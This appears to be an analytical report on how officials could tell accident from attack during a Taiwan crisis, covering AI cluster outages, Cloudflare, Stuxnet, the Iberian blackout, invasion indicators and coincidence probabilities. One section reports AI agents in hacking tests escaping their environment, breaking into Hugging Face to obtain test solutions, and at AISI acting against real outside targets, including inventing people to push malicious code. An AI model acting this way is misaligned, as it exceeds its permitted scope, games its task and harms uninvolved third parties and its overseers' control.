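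With a clear error message, engineers found the faulty machine within about 15 minutes. One hung job took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. In another case, a chip was silently producing wrong numbers, and finding the machines responsible took more than eight hours of testing.

Because idle chips are expensive, ByteDance's system restarts a failed job without waiting for engineers to find the cause. It removes every machine that might be at fault and uses spares instead. In one case it removed six machines and training resumed, but engineers needed several more days of tests to find that two of the six had defective chips. In 19 of the company's largest jobs, nearly 23 percent of failures went away when the system tried again. It treats these as passing faults, such as a network connection that dropped for a moment. This is a sensible way to train a model, but if an official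 in Beijing asked why one of those runs had stopped, often nobody would know.

A restart can also destroy evidence that investigators want. The company might have to leave the cluster idle to preserve that evidence, but the failure looks more serious from abroad the longer the cluster is idle.

### Cloudflare suspects an attack

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on November 18, 2025. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published a detailed account the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. According to Prince (2025), the trouble began at 11:05 UTC with a change to a database's permissions. The change caused a routine query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize automated visitors. Software across the network had a fixed size limit for that file and crashed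 when the file exceeded it.

The first errors reached customers some 15 to 25 minutes after the change. Engineers reasonably suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the result was good or bad depending on which part of the database handled the rebuild. Aisuru, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that floods its targets with traffic, had also recently carried out a series of very large attacks, and people in the company's incident chat worried that this was another.

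Then Cloudflare's status page, where it reports outages to customers, went down too. That page runs on another company's equipment and does not depend on Cloudflare. Some of the engineers thought an attacker must be targeting both. Prince calls the second failure a coincidence.

These specialists had wrongly linked two failures in systems they knew well. They were confident of the real trigger at 13:37, a little more than two hours after the first errors, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Being able to test the explanation helped them most. When they restored an older copy of the file, the errors stopped.

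Officials in another country cannot run such a test and depend on what the operator tells them. For part of those two hours, a Cloudflare engineer might have honestly told a government caller that the outage looked like an attack. In a crisis, that report could still be moving up through an intelligence agency after the engineers had changed their minds.

### Chinese suspicions of American interference

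DeepSeek's service faltered on January 27, 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell. The company said large-scale malicious attacks had forced it to limit new registrations. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's American download chart, so a rush of new users could have caused some of the trouble. But Chinese security companies also reported attacks. QiAnXin said all the IP addresses behind a wave of password-guessing came from the United States, and Chinese state media spread the claim.

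Investigators can use an internet address to locate the last computer in a chain, but someone elsewhere may have rented or hijacked that computer. QiAnXin's researchers also saw two botnets join the attack on DeepSeek. One of them, RapperBot, was for hire, and in August 2025 American prosecutors charged a man in Oregon with running it. An American may therefore have supplied part of the attack, but his customers could have been anywhere, including China. No public evidence connects the American government to the attack.

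On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export rules. Washington had agreed to let sales resume only about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress for chips that report their location, and claimed that, according to American experts, the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

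The inquiry may have had as much to do with trade as with security, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But officials who had argued for a year that the H20 might contain a hidden switch would already suspect the chips if a cluster full of them failed. Nvidia could hardly prove them wrong in a few days, because no test shows for certain that a complicated chip contains nothing hidden. The fear of American tampering also had some basis. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Such trackers cannot stop a training run, but a worried official might disregard that.

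### Stuxnet, sabotage that looked like bad equipment

Engineers in Iran made the opposite mistake. By early 2010, centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant were breaking at an unusual rate because of Stuxnet, a malicious program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012, from interviews with American and other officials, that the Iranians had at first blamed bad parts and poor engineering, as the program's designers had hoped, and had dismissed some of their staff.

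The Iranians had reason to think so, because their centrifuges often broke without sabotage. In *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), the journalist Kim Zetter estimates that the plant would normally have replaced about 800 of its 8,700 machines in a year. International inspectors saw Iran replace between 1,000 and 2,000 within a few months. The total might have revealed the sabotage to someone who kept count and knew the usual rate, though no single broken centrifuge would have.

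A security company in Belarus found the Stuxnet program in June 2010, and other researchers did not work out its purpose until the autumn. Symantec, an American security company, later identified a version that was already circulating in November 2007, so the sabotage may have gone unrecognized for more than two years.

Sabotage of a frontier training run could also pass for ordinary hardware failure. ByteDance already has trouble with chips that give wrong results without any error message, and one wrong result can spread to every other machine in the run, making its source hard to trace. If a foreign intelligence service spoiled a run this way, the engineers would most likely look for a faulty part, as the Iranians did. They would be right to start there, because parts fail often. A change in the pattern of failures might make them suspicious, such as a rise in unexplained failures that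 continues after they have replaced the hardware.

### Intrusions that no government ordered

After two incidents in July 2026, an investigator who finds an intruder can no longer safely assume that a person decided to break in.

On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its internal network over a weekend and taken credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used its own AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, when this would usually have taken days. But it did not know who had run the attacking system or which model the system used, and it called in law enforcement. When Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported what the intruder had done on July 20, the culprit was still unknown.

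The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in. It had been testing how well several of them could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards reduced, but nobody had picked Hugging Face as a target. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of the closed test environment and onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test solutions, and broke in to get them.

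The victim's investigators had worked very fast, but the public learned who was responsible only because the company disclosed its role. In the five days before that, the known facts would have fitted a criminal gang or an intelligence service equally well. Hugging Face thought the attacker might have used a freely downloadable model. Many of the best such models are Chinese, so someone who already suspected China could have started building a case against it.

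The other incident took place at a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), where the security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28. The institute had been running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had internet access and the developers' misuse filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in ten of 122 attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human reviewer refused to approve it, and AISI found no sign that anyone had been harmed.

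If a victim had correctly traced one of those actions to its source, it would have found a research system of the British government and could easily have concluded that Britain had attacked. That conclusion would have been false, because no British official had ordered the action or known about it. Investigators who trace an intrusion to a government's computers still have to show that someone in the government intended it.

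Neither incident shut down a data center, and both began in tests with safeguards reduced, so an AI system acting on its own is still an unlikely reason for a Chinese cluster to stop. But the incidents make an American denial less reliable. If Beijing asked whether Americans had been in its network, the White House could deny it in good faith and be wrong, because a company might not yet have discovered what its own model had done.

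### How long an answer takes

The Iberian blackout shows how long it can take to explain a major failure when nearly everyone wants the answer. At 12:32 on April 28, 2025, power plants in Spain began to disconnect from the grid, and about 90 seconds later mainland Spain and Portugal had lost all their electricity. Power was back within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

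Well before that, on the afternoon of the blackout, the president of Andalusia, Juan Manuel Moreno, said that everything pointed to a cyberattack, The Olive Press' *'A blackout of this magnitude can only be caused by a cyberattack'* (2025) reported. On April 29 Red Eléctrica, the company that runs the Spanish grid, ruled an attack out, but Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez was not ready to do so, according to Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack* (2025). A judge had meanwhile opened an inquiry into possible cyberterrorism. The Insider's *Spain declares blackout investigation over suspected cyberattack "secret"* (2025) says that he pointed to an earlier case in which hackers backed by Russian military intelligence had disrupted Ukraine's power supply. That case was evidence only that such an attack was possible.

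After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, a Spanish government committee took until June 17 to report that excessive voltage had caused it and that there had been no cyberattack. The committee had examined more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025). In October, the association of European grid operators published a factual account, ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), but had yet to publish its analysis of the root causes. A National High Court judge closed his case on January 12, 2026, having found not even minimal signs of sabotage, according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026). The final European report, ENTSO-E (2026), came out on March 20 and attributed the blackout to a combination of many factors, among them gaps in voltage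 control and generators that disconnected one after another.

Red Eléctrica's statement about an attack, made one day after the blackout, was correct, but outsiders had little way of knowing that. The company was speaking about its own grid, which the government committee later found had lacked sufficient voltage control. Independent investigators took seven weeks to confirm the statement and almost eleven months to explain the blackout fully.

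| Case | First sound finding | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare outage | About 2 hours, the faulty file | Same day |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hours of analysis, what the intruder did | 5 days after disclosure, who was responsible |
| AISI test incident | About 1 hour from the alert, the agent's attack on a public project | 87 days, why the agent did it |
| Iberian blackout | 1 day, no attack on the grid operator | 50 days for the Spanish report, 326 for the European one |
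| Stuxnet | Over 2 years from the earliest known version, the malicious program | Several more months, its target |

The date used for AISI's fuller explanation is October 23, when AISI published it in a study. The comparison is loose because the investigators were answering different questions. It also covers only cases that became famous, and most training failures would be quicker to explain.

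In the invented case, leaders have hours, or at most a few days. The cluster's own engineers could well find a bad file or a failed cooling pump in that time. If the cause is a subtle fault in the chips, they may have restarted the cluster without learning why it failed. If somebody broke in, they may know what the intruder did but not who it was. Early suspicions of an attack were wrong at Cloudflare and in Spain, which is a reason to give some weight to an operator who denies an attack on the first day. But the Iranian engineers were also wrong when they first blamed bad parts, so an operator's denial is not conclusive.

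Spain also had advantages that would be missing in a Taiwan crisis. Two experts from grid operators unaffected by the blackout led the European panel, whose 49 members came from grid companies and regulators. No such panel would enter a Chinese AI cluster. Beijing might know within two days that a cooling pump had failed but say nothing, out of embarrassment or to keep Washington from learning how long the cluster would be down.

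## Telling a Chinese military exercise from preparation for an attack

American and Taiwanese intelligence services have watched the PLA for decades, and Taiwan's defense ministry publishes a daily count of Chinese aircraft and ships near the island. But the PLA would use the same aircraft and ships in a drill as in an attack. A president who sees only the daily count on day 1 of the invented case can tell that the PLA is active, but not whether it is holding a drill or preparing to attack.

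### Lists made in peacetime

Warning analysts prepare for this problem ahead of any crisis by listing the steps another country's forces would have to take before they could attack. They base the list on how those forces plan and fight, and call each step an indicator. When tension rises, they check which steps the other side has taken, and whether it would have taken them even if it were not planning to attack. Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades as a warning analyst for the US government, set out this method in her handbook *Anticipating Surprise* (2002).

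The PLA flies fighters near Taiwan, sends carriers into the Pacific and fires live ammunition every year, so none of these is much of a warning. Better indicators are steps that are hard to undo and expensive for a country that isn't going to war. Refrigerated blood keeps for about six weeks, so an army that stockpiles it must soon use it or throw it away. A ferry that the navy has requisitioned earns nothing from passengers. A government that freezes foreign assets or brings its citizens home will frighten investors for a long time. If Beijing only wants to send a political message, it has good reason to avoid these steps.

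Even a costly step doesn't prove that China is preparing to attack. *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (Culver, 2022) says that China stopped discharging soldiers in 2007 as it increased the pressure on Taiwan before elections there, but no attack followed. Armies also rehearse some of these steps. In April 2022, officials in Guangdong province practiced mobilization, which means putting forces, supplies and civilian resources on a war footing. A leaked recording of the drill refers to almost 1,000 ships, 20 airports and hundreds of thousands of people. The PLA has also used civilian ferries in landing drills. Analysts therefore look for many costly steps at once, on a larger scale and for longer than a rehearsal would need.

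### Culver's timetable for an invasion

John Culver, who retired from the CIA in 2020 after 35 years of work on East Asia, argued that China could not keep preparations for an invasion secret. He wrote his list of indicators when some Americans were predicting that China could attack as early as 2024.

| Time before the invasion | What Culver expected to see |
|---|---|
| At least a year | Factories sharply increase production of missiles and rockets |
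| 6 to 12 months | The PLA stops discharging soldiers and officers |
| 3 to 6 months | Most regular training stops, and nearly all major equipment goes in for maintenance |
| At least 3 or 4 months | The Communist Party orders national mobilization, and provinces take over ships, ferries, trains and trucks |
| No exact time given | Beijing tightens controls on moving money abroad, sells foreign assets, stockpiles medicine, rations oil and restricts travel by the elite |
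| No exact time given | Field hospitals open near ports, the public gives blood, command posts move to hidden sites and the PLA cancels leave |

Many of these steps would be public. China has not ordered national mobilization since 1979, and Culver expected Chinese newspapers and broadcasters to report such an order. Foreign manufacturers would notice when their suppliers switched to war work, and hobbyists who track airliners would see normal flights disrupted.

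If the PLA would stop most regular training three to six months before an invasion, a month with many routine training sorties is weak evidence that no invasion is coming soon. A long, unexplained drop in sorties could be more worrying.

Culver pointed out in October 2022 that preparations for a war in 2024 should already have begun, and that they had not. No invasion came in 2024, but this is only weak evidence in his favor, since anyone who predicts peace over Taiwan in a given year has so far been right. The main weakness of his list is that nobody has been able to test it. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so Culver had to reason from what a modern war would consume and what the PLA's drills look like.

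### Blockades, and drills that become attacks

The long warning Culver expects applies to a full invasion. China could instead seize small Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast, blockade Taiwan's ports or choke off its trade. These actions would need much less preparation, though Culver thinks they probably could not make Taiwan surrender.

The Gatestone Institute, an American advocacy group with hawkish views on China, published a reply to Culver that same month. It argued that a Chinese first strike need not look like the Normandy landings, and that Americans might not learn of one until months later. That could be true of a covert attack, such as one on a computer network, but it seems implausible for an army crossing 100 miles of sea.

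Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in February 2025 that China was getting very close to the point where an exercise could hide the warning signs of a real operation. The PLA would send out ships and aircraft for what looked like another drill, and they would already be in position when the order to attack came. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* (2024), by Bonny Lin and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a milder scenario. China's coast guard would start inspecting merchant ships bound for Taiwan and call it law enforcement, while the navy stayed in the background.

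In either case the clearest evidence would come only once the operation had started, when a Chinese ship stopped a freighter or an area stayed closed after the exercise was due to end. There might still be some earlier warning, because Beijing would expect sanctions after a blockade as well as after an invasion, and so would have a motive to move money and stockpile oil beforehand. But it might skip those steps if it planned to stop ships for only a week. Attacking with whatever forces happened to be at sea would leave the PLA poorly supplied for a long war. That is a reason for Beijing not to try it, but its leaders may discount the risk if they expect to win quickly.

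### Egypt in 1973 and Russia in 2022

Egypt used exercises to hide its attack on Israel in October 1973. Its army had called up reservists and sent them home about 20 times that year. In May, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered an expensive alert against an attack that didn't come. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had said war was unlikely, so the episode gave him more authority.

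When Egyptian troops gathered at the Suez Canal at the end of September 1973, Cairo said they were there for an exercise. Benjamin Siman-Tov, an Israeli intelligence officer, warned in writing on October 1 and 3 that the exercise might be cover for war, but his superior did not pass the warnings on. On October 4 Egypt released some of its reservists, which looked reassuring. That night the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Israeli military intelligence could not explain the evacuation, which an ordinary exercise would not have prompted. Its analysts still rated war as unlikely because they believed Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6.

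Repeated false alarms made the Israelis less alert, but they also received a good indicator in time and interpreted it to fit what they already believed. The opposite mistake is to take an exercise for an attack, and the usual example is NATO's Able Archer exercise of 1983.

Russia's buildup around Ukraine began with a false alarm. In spring 2021 Moscow massed about 100,000 troops near the border, called the deployment an exercise, and then announced a withdrawal. Troops gathered again that autumn, and in February 2022 Russia held joint drills in Belarus. On February 15 it announced that some units were going home, and nine days later it invaded.

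Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States had warned of an invasion for months, while several European governments doubted it. They largely agreed on how many Russian troops were near the border. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde afterwards that French analysts had thought Russia's losses in conquering Ukraine would be far too high and that it had other options. They were right about the losses, but Russia attacked anyway. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began.

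Washington had intelligence about Vladimir Putin's plans as well as pictures of his troops. It also saw preparations that would be expensive for a mere exercise. In late January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, which Ukraine's deputy defense minister denied. Culver recalls that Washington began releasing its evidence almost four months before the invasion, and expects it would do the same before an attack on Taiwan.

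The Israeli and French analysts both had sensible reasons to think an attack would be a bad idea, and they gave those reasons more weight than the evidence they saw. Anyone who thinks an invasion of Taiwan would be ruinous for China, as Culver does, could make the same mistake. His list is useful partly because it does not depend on Xi sharing that view.

### The counts for November 2026

Taiwan's defense ministry counted 294 Chinese military sorties near the island in November 2026, the highest monthly total of the year. That was about 30 percent above the average for the earlier months, which was about 226 based on Connell's figures. But the ministry had counted 402 sorties in November 2025 and 420 in November 2024. An official could truthfully tell a president that Chinese air activity was at its highest of the year, or that it had fallen by more than a quarter since the previous November.

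Most of the increase came from November 1 to 4, when the ministry counted 111 aircraft, including 49 on November 2, the busiest day of the year. Over the other 26 days of the month, it counted an average of seven a day, slightly fewer than in October.

The November 2 peak does not look like a large version of the PLA's usual joint combat readiness patrol. The ministry announced four of these patrols that month, but none that day. On the patrol days, most of the aircraft crossed the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait. The ministry reported no aircraft crossing it on November 2, although Chinese aircraft did so on 15 days that month.

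On November 28, the day of Taiwan's local elections, the ministry counted no aircraft. Beijing may have wanted to avoid angering voters, but the patrol it held the day before makes that less likely, since the 33 aircraft counted then made it the fifth busiest day of the year. Bad weather or a rest after the patrol would explain the empty day equally well, and one day is far too short to be the long halt in training on Culver's list.

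An average of fewer than eight Chinese warships a day were near Taiwan, the highest monthly average of 2026 but far too few for an invasion. Sightings of coast guard and other government ships fell by half from October. The argument that China had a much larger deployment under way depends on ships farther from Taiwan, which the ministry's daily count excludes.

### One large exercise or several operations

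A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that China had massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels in the region in early November. The official described simulated attacks on foreign militaries and on cities, and ships from three of the PLA's regional commands working together. The official called it "silent intimidation" before that month's international meetings, and compared China to a robber who lets a bank teller see the outline of a gun without setting off the alarm. A foreign intelligence source also thought the silence was deliberate.

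Two Washington think tanks, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, reached a similar view on November 6. According to *美智庫示警* (洪, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, they assessed that China might be rehearsing the isolation of Taiwan. They noted that Beijing had publicly named its last four large exercises aimed at the island. By not naming this one, they suggested, it might be trying to make such deployments look routine and give its opponents less time to detect a real blockade or invasion.

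Beijing presented the aircraft carrier Liaoning's voyage as routine. Its navy had announced on October 14 that the carrier was leaving for the western Pacific. *Liaoning carrier group expands operations in western Pacific* (Li, 2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, repeats the navy's statement that the voyage was part of its annual training plan and not directed at any country. The carrier had made a similar voyage a few months earlier. *Liaoning carrier group finishes far-sea drill* (Liang, 2026), also in the Global Times, describes more than 40 days of training that ended on June 22.

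The route of the carrier Liaoning gives some support to two explanations. It could have been heading for a planned meeting with the other fleets in early November, or it could have been on an ordinary voyage when a separate operation began. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) traces the carrier from a passage near Okinawa on October 14, through the South China Sea and around the southern Philippines, to waters northeast of Luzon on November 4. It came within about 15 nautical miles of Philippine territory, which a Philippine military spokesman called a periodic activity and no cause for alarm. *China's Aircraft Carrier Liaoning Is Circling the Philippines With 288 Missile Cells* (Balestrieri, 2026) reports that American and Japanese forces held an exercise, Keen Sword, in the Philippine Sea from October 19 to 29. OpenAI also published its local smoothing proof during the voyage.

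Yang, who studied the surge for CSIS, thinks several operations probably overlapped. There was a recent precedent in July, when China flew joint patrols with Russia, sent its coast guard east of Taiwan and tested a missile in the Pacific. CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) says these moves were not necessarily coordinated, but that they all helped make a wider range of operations routine.

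The figure of 100 vessels is hard to interpret. The Taiwanese official gave no list of them. Japan, which publishes the hull numbers of many of the Chinese warships it sees, had identified at least 17 navy and coast guard vessels by October 28. By November 13 other officials counted around 70, but only inside the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, so the drop may partly reflect a smaller search area. Large deployments late in the year are also becoming routine. Reuters reported more than 100 Chinese ships in East Asian waters in early December 2025, and Taiwan reported about 90 in December 2024. Taiwan's ministry expected a large deployment this time too, and said on October 15 that it was watching for big drills, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026).

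Both governments also had reasons to describe the surge as they did. Taipei was waiting for Trump to approve an arms package and wanted foreign attention before he met Xi. Beijing was about to host that meeting and would not have wanted to look threatening.

Evidence about who gave the orders would do most to settle the dispute. Taipei is right about a single exercise if one headquarters directed all three fleets and the carrier on a common schedule, while Yang is right if each fleet was following its own training plan. Intelligence services may already know from intercepted messages. Outsiders could look at ship tracks to see whether the groups met, shared supply ships and went home together. The most likely answer may be that the three fleets practiced together for a few days while the carrier and the coast guard followed their own plans.

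Neither answer would mean that the surge was preparation for an invasion. If China had been planning to invade this winter, national mobilization would have come in the summer or early autumn by Culver's timetable, and foreign analysts would probably not have spent November debating the number of exercises. The Star's *What does China’s massive warplane build-up say about its combat readiness?* (2026) reports that fighters, transports and tankers massed at remote bases, which is the closest match to one of Culver's indicators. He expected the PLA to prepare places to rearm and repair aircraft away from bases that the United States would bomb, so the move deserves attention. Observers thought it might be a test of logistics and command. Large deliveries of missiles to those airfields, or aircraft that stayed there for months, would be more alarming.

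The removal of senior officers is harder to interpret. In October the Communist Party confirmed the expulsion of 16 of them, including Zhang Youxia, formerly one of the PLA's two most senior generals. Morris and colleagues note that the PLA lost a lot of operational experience in the purges. Most leaders would avoid that just before a difficult war, but Xi could also be removing people who might have argued against one.

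### How the surge differed from the named exercises of 2025

| | Strait Thunder-2025A | Justice Mission 2025 | Autumn 2026 surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 1–2, 2025 | December 29–30, 2025 | October to November 2026, with no agreed start or end |
| What Beijing announced | An exercise aimed at Taiwan | An exercise aimed at Taiwan, with closed areas and hours | The carrier's "routine training" |
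| Most aircraft near Taiwan in a day | 76 | 130 | 49 |
| Firing | Long-range rockets in the East China Sea | Rockets into waters around Taiwan | A submarine-launched missile, according to a Taiwanese official |

The Taiwanese official said the naval deployment of early November was larger than the one for Justice Mission 2025. The air deployment was much smaller. The named exercises were short and highly publicized, and Beijing openly called them warnings to Taiwan's government. The 2026 surge lasted weeks and covered a far larger area. This could mean the navy was learning to operate far from home, or that it was practicing to keep American ships away from Taiwan. Taiwan's defense minister, Wellington Koo, described "area denial" drills, which would fit practice at keeping American ships away.

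Activity near Taiwan had been leveling off before then. CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* found that activity increased over the year as a whole but plateaued close to the island from May to December. Its explanations include relations among Washington, Beijing and Taipei at the time, a growing preference for operating farther out at sea, and the effects of the purges. CSIS doubts that China's aims had changed. If the same causes were still at work in 2026, one shift in training could explain both fewer aircraft near Taiwan and more ships in the Pacific. An analyst who looked at only one of them would then get the trend wrong.

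### Day 1 of the invented case

When China begins unannounced drills around Taiwan, leaders need to assess the risks of an invasion and a blockade separately. Most of the evidence about an invasion would have appeared months earlier. If intelligence services have seen no mobilization, no halt to military discharges and no rush to protect China's financial assets, a landing within days is very unlikely, however many sorties China is flying.

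They could not be nearly as confident about a blockade. The most useful reports would come from merchant captains and port authorities, who would know within hours if Chinese ships had begun stopping traffic. For a president, one confirmed boarding on day 1 would be better evidence of a blockade than sightings of another 50 aircraft. In November 2026 China's coast guard made two "law-enforcement patrols" in waters east of Taiwan where the island claims economic rights. Vigil Consilium's *Taiwan Strait weekly brief* (2026), from a little-known research site, recorded no boarding, inspection or closed area from November 22 to 28.

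When Beijing doesn't announce a drill, analysts also have no published end date, so they can't tell whether it has gone on too long. In December 2025, by contrast, the PLA published the areas it was closing for live fire and the hours of the closures, so ships that stayed on afterwards would have been a warning.

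## Working out whether two events at once are connected

If Beijing does not announce when a drill will end, a crisis can last for weeks, and the longer it lasts, the more likely an AI event is to happen during it. To judge whether the two are connected, officials should first estimate how often they would coincide by chance. The rates and probabilities below are illustrative, except those from named studies.

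### The chance of a coincidence

Suppose that AI events come at random, regardless of what the PLA does, at an average rate r. In a crisis of length D there will be rD of them on average. To find the chance of having none, divide the crisis into a great many short moments, each with a tiny chance of an event, and multiply together the chances that each moment passes quietly. The product approaches e^(−rD), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one AI event is therefore:

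1 − e^(−rD)

Major model releases happen about once a week, so for a 14-day crisis, r is 1 per week, D is 2 weeks and rD is 2. Since e^(−2) is about 0.135, the chance of at least one release during the crisis is about 86 percent.

A long outage at a leading AI cluster might happen only twice a year. In that case rD is 2 × 14/365, or 0.077, and the chance of an outage during a 14-day crisis is 7.4 percent. About one in every 14 such crises would still include an outage by chance.

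### From a coincidence to the probability of a plan

A 7.4 percent chance of coincidence does not mean a 92.6 percent chance of a plan. To judge that, analysts need two more numbers: how probable a coordinated plan seemed before the AI event, and how probable the overlap would be if there were a plan. Say these are 1 percent and 0.9. (A real plan might misfire or run late, so the second number is below 1.)

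For the weekly release, the calculation has four steps:

1. Turn the 1 percent into odds: 1 to 99, or 0.0101.
2. Divide the probability of the overlap under a plan by its probability without one. This is the likelihood ratio: 0.9/0.865 = 1.04.
3. Multiply the two: 0.0101 × 1.04 = 0.0105.
4. Turn the odds back into a probability: 0.0105/1.0105 = 1.04 percent.

The release has moved the estimate from 1 percent to 1.04 percent, which is almost nothing.

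For the outage, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.074, or about 12. The odds of a plan rise to 0.123, which is a probability of 0.123/1.123, or 11 percent. An adviser could truthfully tell the president either that a plan now looked eleven times as probable as before or that there was an 89 percent chance of no plan, and the two descriptions might lead to very different decisions.

Even 11 percent is too high if other rare events, such as a stolen model, a fire at a chip factory or a cut undersea cable, would have alarmed leaders just as much. If there are ten such kinds of event and each happens twice a year, there are 20 alarming events a year. That makes rD 20 × 14/365, or 0.767, and the chance of at least one in a 14-day crisis 54 percent. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.536, or 1.7, and the probability of a plan falls to about 1.7 percent.

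This correction is right only if the suspected plan could have produced any of the ten. If an agent had warned a month earlier of a plot against this particular cluster, its failure would match the warning, and the ratio of 12 would stand. Analysts can tell the two situations apart if they write down beforehand which coincidences would worry them. Without that record, they could very easily believe after the event that they had been watching that cluster all along.

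The results depend even more on the starting figure, for which nobody has a firm basis.

| Probability of a plan before the AI event | After a weekly kind of event | After a twice-yearly outage | After any of ten twice-yearly kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.04% | 11% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 58% | 16% |

Two officials could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether a plan was more likely than not, because one initially put the chance of a plan at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent. If they argue only about the outage, they will probably not find out why they disagree.

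Analysts also have some choice in how long they say the crisis lasted, and someone who chooses after seeing the dates can get nearly any answer. If they count only the three days around the outage, the outage had a 1.6 percent chance of falling in that window at random, and a prior probability of 1 percent that the two events are connected rises to 36 percent. If they count all 61 days of October and November, as one might for the 2026 surge, it rises only to 3 percent.

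### Overlapping nuclear alarms

In the 1980s, researchers made similar calculations for false warnings of nuclear attack. The mathematician Linn Sennott, in *Overlapping False Alarms* (1988), used American records of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984, or 144 a year. Operators were so used to single alarms that one would not start a war. Sennott worried about a second alarm arriving before anyone had explained the first, because the two would seem to confirm each other.

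Sennott treated alarms like customers joining a queue with one server. If n alarms arrive each year and each takes a time d to resolve, there are about n²d overlaps a year, so doubling the number of alarms quadruples the overlaps. She assumed each alarm took 3.5 minutes. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so 144 alarms a year would produce 144 × 144 × 3.5 / 525,600 = 0.14 overlaps a year, or about one every seven years.

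Sennott also calculated how often a false radar alarm would seem to confirm a false satellite alarm. The United States relied on both kinds of sensor reporting an attack. Because satellites see a missile first, the dangerous case is a radar alarm that begins while a satellite alarm is still unresolved. This happens a·b·d1 times a year, where a and b are the numbers of satellite and radar alarms a year and d1 is the time taken to resolve each satellite alarm. With 100 of each and 3.5 minutes to resolve a satellite alarm, it happens once in 15 years.

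With a Taiwan crisis and an AI event, either can begin first. A crisis of length d1 overlaps an AI event of length d2 if the AI event begins during the crisis, or less than d2 before it. The expected number of overlaps a year is therefore:

a·b·(d1 + d2)

If each year has two crises of 14 days and two outages of three days, we would expect about 0.19 overlaps a year (2 × 2 × 17/365), or one about every five years. But Sennott measured an alarm by how long it took to resolve, and resolving an outage can take much longer than repairing it. If investigators need 50 days to find the cause, as they did for the first official report on Spain's blackout, the expected number rises to 0.70 overlaps a year. Faster diagnosis would leave fewer outages unexplained when a crisis began.

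*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) estimates the risk of false alarms during a crisis. It assumes that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has landed. Under that assumption, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. In the formula for a single coincidence, that chance corresponds to an average of 0.69 such alarms per crisis.

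*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models several kinds of alarm, multiplying the rate of each by the chance that leaders would believe it and launch, then adding the results. It also accounts for how often crises happen, putting the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis between 0 and 6 percent, most likely 2, and its length between 13 and 30 days. That averages about half a day of crisis a year, yet roughly half of the modeled risk of mistaken war falls in that time. The ranges are very wide. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the yearly probability of a mistaken launch could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20.

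The model lowers the standard of evidence during crises, which partly explains why so much of the risk falls in them. According to the *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett and colleagues, a positive report from one type of sensor would be enough evidence in a crisis, and operators would treat the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a sign of attack. RAND, an American research organization, describes Russian officers having to decide quickly whether sabotage caused a loss of communications, a question that becomes more urgent when tension is high. If officials treated AI cluster outages the same way, an outage they would have considered a technical problem a month earlier would become evidence of war, even though they knew no more about its cause.

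*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, later extended this work to 14 scenarios, which vary by whether a crisis or a conventional war comes first and by the type of false alarm. No comparable model exists for AI events, and a good one would be hard to build because they have no equivalent of the 1,152 recorded alarms.

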